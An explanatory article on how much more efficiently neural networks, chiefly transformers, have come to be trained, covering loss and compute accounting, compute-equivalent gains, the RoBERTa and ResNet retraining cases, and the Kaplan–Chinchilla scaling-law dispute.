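# Training the same neural networks more efficiently: how large the gains have been and how often better methods came as a surprise

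## How a transformer is trained and how an efficiency gain is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its architecture is fixed and consists of the layers, the connections between them and what each layer computes. The training method determines how the weights get their values and includes the objective, the optimizer, the data, the schedule and how effort is divided between a larger network and more data. Researchers call the arithmetic done in training "compute" and count it in FLOPs, which are single operations on real numbers.

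Since 2012, researchers have repeatedly found ways to train a network of a given design to the same quality with much less compute, or to a higher quality with the same compute. Some of these discoveries needed no new hardware or architecture, and it is not obvious why nobody made them sooner. Most of the documented gains are for the transformer, the architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use.

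### From text to loss

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose tokenizer many experiments still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each prediction is a list of 50,257 probabilities that add up to one.

The network turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step updates each vector using the vectors at earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the dominant design in language modelling before 2017, has to process a text one token at a time. A transformer processes all positions at once during training, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement*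 (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes as its main advantage. However, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

Training requires a score for the model's guesses, called the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0 for a probability of 1, 1.39 for 0.25 and 4.61 for 0.01. The loss is the average penalty over many tokens. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25, its loss would be (0.69 + 2.30 + 1.39)/3, or 1.46.

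Perplexity is e raised to the loss. Loss and log-perplexity are therefore the same quantity, though people tend to say log-perplexity when the text was held back from training. The loss of 1.46 here gives a perplexity of about 4.3, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. Loss also measures compression, because a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. A loss of 1.46 corresponds to about 2.1 bits per token. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training a language model as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

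No model can bring the loss to zero, because what people write is not fully predictable. The irreducible loss, or floor, is the part that no amount of training can remove, and its size depends on the text. The rest is the reducible loss.

### Gradients and the optimizer's step

An untrained network has random weights and gives every token nearly equal probability, so with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens its loss is about ln 50,257, or 10.8. To lower the loss, the training program needs the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. Measuring these rates by changing one weight at a time would take a separate run of the network for each weight, and there may be billions of them.

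Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. The program first runs the network forward, stores the intermediate results and computes the loss. It then works out how the loss depends on the last layer's output. From this, it uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradient for the last layer's weights and how the loss depends on the output of the layer before. It repeats this calculation for each earlier layer until it reaches the input.

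The optimizer turns the gradient into new weights. The simplest rule, gradient descent, subtracts a small multiple of the gradient:

w_new = w − η·g

Here g is the gradient for the weight w, and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01 and g = 2, a weight of 0.80 becomes 0.78. In practice the program estimates g from a batch of text instead of the whole corpus, and this method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam, for years the usual choice for transformers, also keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight. The program repeats the update with a new batch many thousands of times. A schedule typically raises the learning rate at first and lowers it later.

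Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is the next word in the text. Teaching slides from Vassar College (2025) call this self-supervised training. Pretraining is self-supervised training on a large corpus, and it is the first and usually the largest stage. Post-training follows, and includes reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards the model for good answers instead of scoring it against existing text. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants, among other things. Pretraining loss does not measure these gains because it describes the raw model, before post-training.

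### Counting the compute

A simple estimate gives the cost of pretraining. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward sweep does about twice that work, because each layer has to produce two results. The total is 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so for N parameters and D tokens:

C ≈ 6·N·D

Training a network with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. This estimate leaves out the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, the parameter count should include only the parameters used for a given token.

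The same 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs could also train a model with two billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. Which split gives the lower loss can't be calculated from the formula and has to be found by experiment. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that many developers had been using the wrong split.

### Four sources of efficiency

When a developer reaches an old level of quality with less compute, the saving can come from the training method in the narrow sense, such as a better optimizer, schedule or division of compute. It can also come from small changes to the architecture, such as a different way of encoding word order, from better data, or from faster software, which does the same arithmetic in less time. What follows is mainly about the training method in the narrow sense. Data are part of the training method in the broad sense, but a cleaner corpus can help even if nobody has learned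 anything new about optimization, so it makes sense to count the contribution of data separately where the evidence allows.

Estimates of efficiency gains often combine several sources of improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques together in *AI software progress*. The much-quoted estimate that the compute needed for a given quality of language model halves every eight months also combines them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) acknowledged that their earlier estimate for image recognition, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, also includes improvements in the libraries that chip vendors supply.

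Experiments can partly separate the sources of an efficiency gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, they attributed a 12.0-fold gain to the data and a 3.7-fold gain to the recipes. The figure for recipes combines the effects of architecture and optimizer.

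Training data can also take compute to produce, and a measured efficiency gain may leave that compute out. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That is a saving of more than thirtyfold only if the compute used to train BERT is left out.

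### Compute-equivalent gain

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured progress as the fall in the compute needed to reach a past result. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) called a related measure the "compute-equivalent gain". This is the number of times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Davidson and colleagues looked for cases in which a small model with some enhancement beat a larger model without it, and compared their training compute.

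Scaling laws allow a more exact treatment. If a developer splits compute sensibly between parameters and data, the loss often follows a simple curve over a wide range. Suppose the old and new methods follow

L_old = E + A·C^(−α)

L_new = E + A′·C^(−α′)

where E is the floor, which both share because it belongs to the text. Train with the new method at compute C, and let C_old be the compute at which the old method reaches the same loss. The floor cancels:

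A·C_old^(−α) = A′·C^(−α′)

C_old = (A/A′)^(1/α) · C^(α′/α)

Dividing by C gives the gain:

G(C) = (A/A′)^(1/α) · C^(α′/α − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the constant (A/A′)^(1/α). On a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute, the new method's line is then parallel to the old one. If α′ is larger than α, the new line is steeper and the gain grows with C, so it is scale-dependent.

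In the constant case, if α = 0.05 and a new method cuts the reducible loss by 5%, the gain is (1/0.95)²⁰, so the old method would need about 2.8 times the compute to match it. The smaller the exponent, the more compute the old method needs to match a given improvement in loss. The value 0.05 is illustrative. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fitted 0.093 for a modern transformer, and at that exponent the same 5% cut is equivalent to about 1.7 times the compute. A gain calculated from a difference in loss therefore means little without the exponent used to calculate it.

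If α′ is 0.055 while α stays at 0.05, each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. Five tenfold rises multiply it by 3.2, so a method with a 1.5-fold gain in a 10¹⁹-FLOP experiment would have a 4.7-fold gain at 10²⁴ FLOPs, if both curves hold that far. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which mixture-of-experts models have a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOPs and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵. An exponent about 11% larger is enough to produce this. Differences of that size are hard to see in small experiments, and a method with a steeper curve may even do worse at small scales.

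The comparison between LSTMs and transformers is a measured example. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, which implies that the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold rise in its compute. In their small training runs the advantage was 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5. (They define the gain as a function of the old method's compute. By that convention it grows about 1.9-fold per tenfold rise, from the same two curves.)

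All of this assumes that each curve shows its method at its best. If the baseline is badly tuned, the gain from the method that replaces it looks larger than it is. Dropout, for example, randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with the dropout settings that an influential 2017 paper recommended, it reached a loss of 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout. Based on a rough extension of their own LSTM curve, lowering the loss that much would otherwise take about eight times the compute.

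Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. A run of 10²⁴ FLOPs with a threefold gain has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴. The choice of reference can greatly change the measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, all of the same design. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against an ordinary transformer. The apparent progress against the LSTM comes entirely from larger training budgets, because the transformers' advantage over it grows with compute.

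### The assumed floor

Researchers have to estimate the floor E because they never observe it directly. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9 and listed published estimates from 1.68 to 2.01, which differ partly because the studies trained on different texts. Suppose that at equal compute the old method reaches a loss of 3.00 and the new one reaches 2.95.

| Assumed floor E | Reducible loss, old and new | Gain if α stays at 0.05 | α refitted to the old curve's slope | Gain with refitted α |
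|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 and 2.95 | 1.4 | 0.017 | 2.7 |
| 1.7 | 1.30 and 1.25 | 2.2 | 0.038 | 2.8 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 and 0.95 | 2.8 | 0.050 | 2.8 |

Taking the exponent from one study and the floor from another can double the estimated efficiency gain without the analyst noticing. The last two columns show the results of refitting α for each floor, so that the old curve keeps the slope it had in the experiments. The estimates then nearly agree, because the data determine how much extra compute a small fall in loss requires.

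When the old method's results are extrapolated, the estimate depends on the assumed loss floor. To lower the loss from 3.00 to 2.40, the old method would need about 90 million times more compute if the floor is 2.0, and about 10 million times more if it is 1.7.

### Why loss, benchmarks and running time disagree

Two models' losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text and with the same tokenizer. Suppose two models predict equally well, with a loss of 0.5 per character, but one's tokens average four characters and the other's average five. Their losses per token are then 2.0 and 2.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses 13 models that OpenAI tested on one fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. However, OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*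 (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this.

Changing the training data causes a similar problem, because a model tends to do well on text that resembles what it trained on. So Patel and Han compared their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, and accepted noisier results.

Benchmarks measure something closer to what users want than pretraining loss does, and they also reflect the effects of post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that among reasoning models with public weights, when pretraining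 loss stays fixed, the index rises 52% as fast as it does for the leading open models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Measuring only pretraining loss can therefore miss a large part of progress. A benchmark gain may exaggerate progress if developers have chosen training data to suit the test.

Running time also depends on the efficiency of software and chips. FlashAttention, a way of organising the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data in and out of memory, speeds up training without changing the FLOP count. An optimizer's gain can be smaller in running time than in steps. If it needs 30% fewer steps but each step takes 20% longer, the gain is a factor of 1.43 in steps but only 1.19 in running time.

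Some published compute-equivalent gains are still calculated from training time. Sanderson and colleagues credited the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with a gain of about 11 over Meta's Llama 3.1 405B because it took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for Llama. The two developers used different chips, and the models differ in architecture, data and software, so one cannot tell from the figure how much the training method contributed. Sanderson and colleagues also warn of confounding factors in the comparison.

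## 2012–2022: existing networks turn out to have been poorly trained

The effect of a training method is easier to see when researchers keep an existing network nearly unchanged but train it differently. In four such cases from 2019 to 2022, retraining raised the network's performance well above its published results. Some of the new recipes used far more compute than the old ones, so better results did not always mean greater efficiency.

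### BERT had barely finished learning

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that learns by filling gaps. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage, hides most of them and scores the model's guesses. BERT's second objective was next-sentence prediction, which meant judging whether one passage followed another in the original text. Google's team reported that BERT did worse without it. By mid-2019 newer models had overtaken BERT. One of them, XLNet, learned to predict tokens in shuffled order, which seemed a natural explanation for its lead.

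In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture, except for a larger vocabulary, and changed the training. They dropped next-sentence prediction and hid different tokens each time they repeated a passage, whereas BERT's training had reused a few fixed patterns. They also increased the batch size from 256 sequences to about 8,000 and the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes.

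On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the large version of BERT had scored 81.8. The new recipe scored 87.3 with roughly the same text. Adding the extra text raised this to 87.7, and training for five times as many steps raised it to 89.4. XLNet's best score was 88.8.

Much of this improvement came from extra compute. BERT had processed 256 million sequences in training, while the first RoBERTa run processed about 800 million and the longest about 4 billion. Surprisingly, BERT could still improve a great deal with more training. Even the longest run showed no sign of overfitting, and Liu and colleagues expected that more training would have helped.

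Liu and colleagues' experiments at equal compute found smaller gains. With the smaller version of BERT, a batch of 2,000 sequences and a retuned learning rate cut perplexity on held-out text from 3.99 to 3.68. Dropping next-sentence prediction and filling each input with continuous text from one document raised the SQuAD score from 78.7 to 79.7. Google's team had found that dropping the objective hurt performance, but Liu and colleagues suggest that the team may have kept feeding the model pairs of passages, and so tested an awkward input format.

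XLNet's objective may still have been useful. When XLNet trained on the small text collection, it scored 87.8 after 256 million sequences, slightly higher than RoBERTa's first run scored after three times as many. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rival methods might also improve with more tuning. But they showed that BERT's published scores were a poor baseline for testing a new objective, because BERT's training had stopped too early.

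### A 2015 image classifier gains five points

ResNet-50 is an image-recognition network from 2015 that researchers still used as a baseline six years later. The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The original ResNet-50 classified 75.3% of the test images correctly, and researchers proposing new architectures often compared their results with a figure close to that.

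In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) pointed out that comparisons between older and newer networks favour the newer one, which usually has a more modern training recipe. They knew of no earlier effort to find the best recipe for ResNet-50. Published accuracies for ResNet-50 already ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%, depending on who had trained it.

Most of the changes had already been published. The new training procedure replaced stochastic gradient descent with LAMB, an optimizer designed for large batches, and lowered the learning rate along a smooth curve instead of in sudden steps. It also used more heavily distorted training images and blended pairs of images together. The standard loss makes all the categories share a total probability of one, but a blend of a dog and a car contains both, so the new loss treated each category as a separate yes-or-no question.

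The longest version of the recipe used 600 passes over the training images and reached 80.4% accuracy. Runs with different random seeds varied by only about 0.1 points, so chance cannot explain a five-point gain. But the original recipe used only 90 passes, so the gain again came partly from extra compute.

The shortest version is better evidence of efficiency. It made 100 passes with images of 160 × 160 pixels instead of 224 × 224. Each image has about half as many pixels, so the whole run takes a little under 60% of the original's arithmetic. It still reached 78.1%, compared with 76.1% for a widely used version of ResNet-50 with the old recipe. (A small part of the difference may come from testing, because Wightman and colleagues also cropped the test images less tightly.)

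Wightman and colleagues had difficulty getting the new loss to work at all with stochastic gradient descent, which helps explain why nobody had found this recipe by improving the old one step by step. Someone who changed only the loss in a 2015 recipe might well have given up on it. A recipe that works well for one network also may not work well for another. One vision transformer did better with the 300-pass version than with the 600-pass version, which suggests that the settings for ResNet-50 did not suit it.

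The ResNet-50 comparison measures gains from training alone, because the architecture stays the same. Broader measures also include gains from better architectures, as with the 44-fold reduction Hernandez and Brown found in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

### A digit recognizer from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Karpathy described it in a 2022 blog post, *Deep Neural Nets*, as the earliest real-world application of a network trained from end to end with backpropagation. The network had about 1,000 neurons and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels.

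Karpathy rebuilt the network and got an error rate of 4.09%, or 82 mistakes on 2,007 test images. He then added modern methods one after another:

| Change | Test error |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 1989 network | 4.09% |
| Modern classification loss | 4.38% |
| Adam-type optimizer | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel, more passes | 2.19% |
| Dropout, a different activation function, still more passes | 1.59% |

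The final network made 32 mistakes, about 60% fewer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) lists this among the few earlier measurements of algorithmic progress.

The first three changes affected only the training, and they account for about three-quarters of the improvement. The last step combined dropout, which acts only during training, with a different activation function, the function each neuron applies to its input, which is part of the architecture. Karpathy found that switching the activation function alone made little difference, so nearly the whole gain came from training. With so few test images, the gains from the first two steps are too small to mean much individually.

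This gain also required more training computation. The final version made 80 passes over the images where the original had made 23, and Karpathy estimated that it would have lengthened the 1989 training run from three days to almost twelve. LeCun's team could have waited that long, and the finished network would have run as fast as the original.

### Dividing compute between parameters and text

The fourth case is how to divide extra compute between a larger network and more data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) studied this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, using transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and concluded that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73, while the amount of text grows only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model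 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

Other developers also made their models larger without training them on more data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question with more than 400 training runs, using models from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways. First they looked for the lowest loss that any of their training curves reached at each level of compute. Then they fixed the compute, varied the model size and found the size with the lowest loss. Finally they fitted a formula to all the results:

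L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, as before. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. (A and α are new constants here, different from those in the earlier curves of loss against compute.)

With C = 6ND, a developer who chooses N has also chosen D = C/(6N). Substituting this gives the loss as a function of model size alone:

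L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term shrinks and the third grows. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero:

−α·A·N^(−α−1) + β·B·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives the condition for the best split:

α·(A/N^α) = β·(B/D^β)

So the two penalties, each multiplied by its exponent, must be equal. If the left side is larger, the developer should move compute from text to parameters, and if the right side is larger, the other way. Solving for N and D gives

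N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half. Model size and text then grow together as the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. If β is larger than α, model size should grow faster than text.

The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, all far from 0.73. By these estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and the training text a little over three times larger. For the largest models then in use, this meant about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two.

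### Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
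| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, average over 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, harder reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Perplexity on WikiText-103 (lower is better) | 7.75 | 7.16 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla beat that score in March 2022, using no more training compute than Gopher.

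According to the formula, Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. With the corrected constants from 2024 discussed below, Gopher's penalty is 0.050 for limited model size and 0.132 for limited text. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.081 and 0.075, which is close to the ideal balance. The predicted loss is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Although this difference is small, a developer using the best split of compute between model size and text could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

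The compute saving is larger if the alternative is to keep training on 300 billion tokens. To match Chinchilla's predicted loss with that much text, a model would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. No model trained on 300 billion tokens would reach a loss below about 1.95, however many parameters it had. Chinchilla's efficiency gain therefore depends on what the developer would have done otherwise and at what scale. In their account of progress up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues credit the change of rule with a 3.7-fold gain, assuming that developers had been following the older rule.

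Chinchilla also had a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text from Gopher, used a variant of Adam called AdamW, and kept a more precise copy of its weights during training. The new optimizer and the extra precision clearly helped in a test on a model with 680 million parameters, so some of Chinchilla's lead must come from these changes. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided most of this problem in a smaller experiment, in which they trained two models with 10²¹ FLOPs each. The model with 2.8 billion parameters, the size their own rule recommended, performed better than the one with 4.7 billion, the size the older rule recommended.

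That experiment took less than 1/250 of Gopher's training compute, so any large developer could have run it in 2020. But at that scale the two rules' model sizes differ by a factor of only 1.6. Extrapolated from there to Gopher's budget, the rules give about 480 billion and 70 billion parameters, a sevenfold difference.

### Why OpenAI's team got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs, in which the learning rate fell to zero only after about 131 billion tokens. They estimated the results of shorter runs from the loss partway through, when the rate was still high. A model whose schedule ends at that earlier point reaches a lower loss, so these estimates made short runs look worse than they would have been. The explanation is plausible, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed only that a badly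 matched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the best split.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They recreated the OpenAI set-up with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time and remeasured the exponent of model size after each correction. The experiments took more than 900 training runs on two text collections.

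| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Schedule matched to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned to model size, constant learning rate after warmup | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(The starting point is above 0.73 because OpenAI's team had measured 0.88 directly and reached 0.73 by adjusting for batch size.)

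The first correction is to count the compute used by a language model's last layer, which turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out. That hardly matters for a large model, but for the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained, it excludes about 90% of the compute. Undercounting the small models' compute changed the slope of the fitted line.

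The second concerns warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. That was longer than the best training run for the smallest models, so they had to process extra text to get through it. This made the best amount of text at small compute budgets look larger than it was. As a result, the best amount of text seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it does, and the best model size seemed to grow faster.

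The last correction, to the optimizer settings, follows similar reasoning. With a batch of half a million tokens, the best run for a small model lasted only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. When Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, learning rate and one of Adam's averaging constants for each model size, the exponent fell to about one half. They never lowered the learning rate during training, so the schedule cannot have been the main cause of the disagreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still attributes OpenAI's result to runs that had not converged.

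*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion almost entirely with algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embeddings, the table that gives each token its starting vector, from the parameter count. Pearce and Song estimated that embeddings make up less than 5% of a model with a billion other parameters but more than 80% of one with a million. Starting from the Chinchilla formula, they calculated that a researcher who excluded embeddings and studied only models of the sizes OpenAI used would have found an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings.

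The two studies disagree about how much the method of counting parameters mattered. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to it, while Porian and colleagues also needed the warmup and the tuning to explain the gap. Both found that the schedule had little effect on the exponent and that the errors were worst in the smallest models. OpenAI's team had left out the embeddings because doing so made models with different numbers of layers fall on a single curve.

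Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their trends would eventually contradict each other, because the recommended amount of text grew too slowly to support the predicted fall in loss. They estimated that this would happen at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher used about 5.8 × 10²³. They suggested that models might by then have learned everything that text could teach them. In hindsight, a simpler explanation is that their rule for dividing compute was wrong.

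### An error in the Chinchilla formula

The DeepMind study had a mistake of its own. Its third method, the fitted formula, recommended a 40-billion-parameter model for Gopher's budget, while the other two recommended nearly 70 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the published charts, and fitted the formula again:

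| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 |

One clue was a confidence interval that ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. This made the values it was minimising so small that it stopped before reaching the best fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text made the formula's predictions even worse.

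According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the old constants imply roughly 70 tokens per parameter and the new ones about 20. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, the new constants give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind had built. The three methods together had suggested a size between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and the team chose the upper end for reasons of data and computational efficiency. The faulty fit therefore did little harm to the model, but it could mislead anyone who used the published constants to plan a larger run.

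*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how the results respond to various disturbances and confirmed the original practical advice. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is not fixed, however. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that higher-quality text favours a lower ratio. The formula is also only an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another that, on one set of training runs, extrapolates to larger models with about a third of the original formula's error.

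### Why developers now train far past the optimum

Chinchilla's rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute but ignores the compute needed to run the model. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, so a model with half the parameters needs about half the compute to run. Hoffmann and colleagues noted this as an advantage of Chinchilla over Gopher. It is also a reason to train a model smaller than the rule recommends on much more text.

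According to the corrected formula, a 35-billion-parameter model could match Chinchilla's predicted loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but once deployed, the smaller model would use 70 billion fewer FLOPs for each token it processed. This reduction would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a popular service can easily exceed.

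Developers have gone much further. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter. By Chinchilla's standard, that is a very inefficient way to reach a given loss, but spending more on training made sense because Meta wanted a model that was cheap to run.

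## 2020–2025: statistical estimates of how fast training became cheaper

Retraining a single network shows the effect of one set of changes. To estimate the overall rate of progress, researchers compare many published models and calculate how much less compute newer ones need for the same performance. Most of their central estimates fall between a 1.7-fold and a sixfold reduction in compute per year, but the uncertainty is wide and the estimates don't all measure the same thing.

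### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown used the simplest method. Their copy of AlexNet included the right answer in its top five guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet's test images. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOPs each one needed to match that accuracy. The best network from 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes over the images and did half as much arithmetic per pass. The compute needed therefore halved about every 16 months, or fell 1.7-fold per year. Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same period. Most researchers who heard the result found the gains surprisingly large and regular.

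The figure of 44 depends on fairly arbitrary details. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the estimated gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule of the later networks, which often made them look two to four times more efficient but hardly changed their final accuracy.

Much of the gain came from architecture. Hernandez and Brown credit sparser connections, shortcuts between layers, normalization of the signals inside the network, automated architecture search and better-chosen network sizes. The rate also varied by task. In translation, the 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, which means the compute required halved every six months.

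Estimates based on a fixed accuracy target also depend on how hard the target is. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months. Early networks might not reach 88% with any realistic amount of compute, so the saving at that target looks enormous.

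For their main estimate, they fitted a formula to published results at all levels of accuracy. In it, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, and the formula for effective compute includes the year:

log C_eff = constant + a·(year − 2012) + b·log C

The halving time is how long the year term takes to match the effect of doubling compute, which is (b/a)·ln 2 years. With the estimated values a = 0.159 and b = 0.154, this is about eight months. Refitting the formula to resampled data gave an average of nine months, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 months. The corresponding time term for data was too small to distinguish from zero.

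### Language models from 2012 to 2023

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues applied this approach to text. They collected results for more than 400 models on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two long-established tests of next-word prediction, and about 231 of the models had all the information they needed. They started from the Chinchilla formula, but let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

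N_eff = N·e^(g_N·(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D·e^(g_D·(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Here Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. Since compute is proportional to N·D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every

T = ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years

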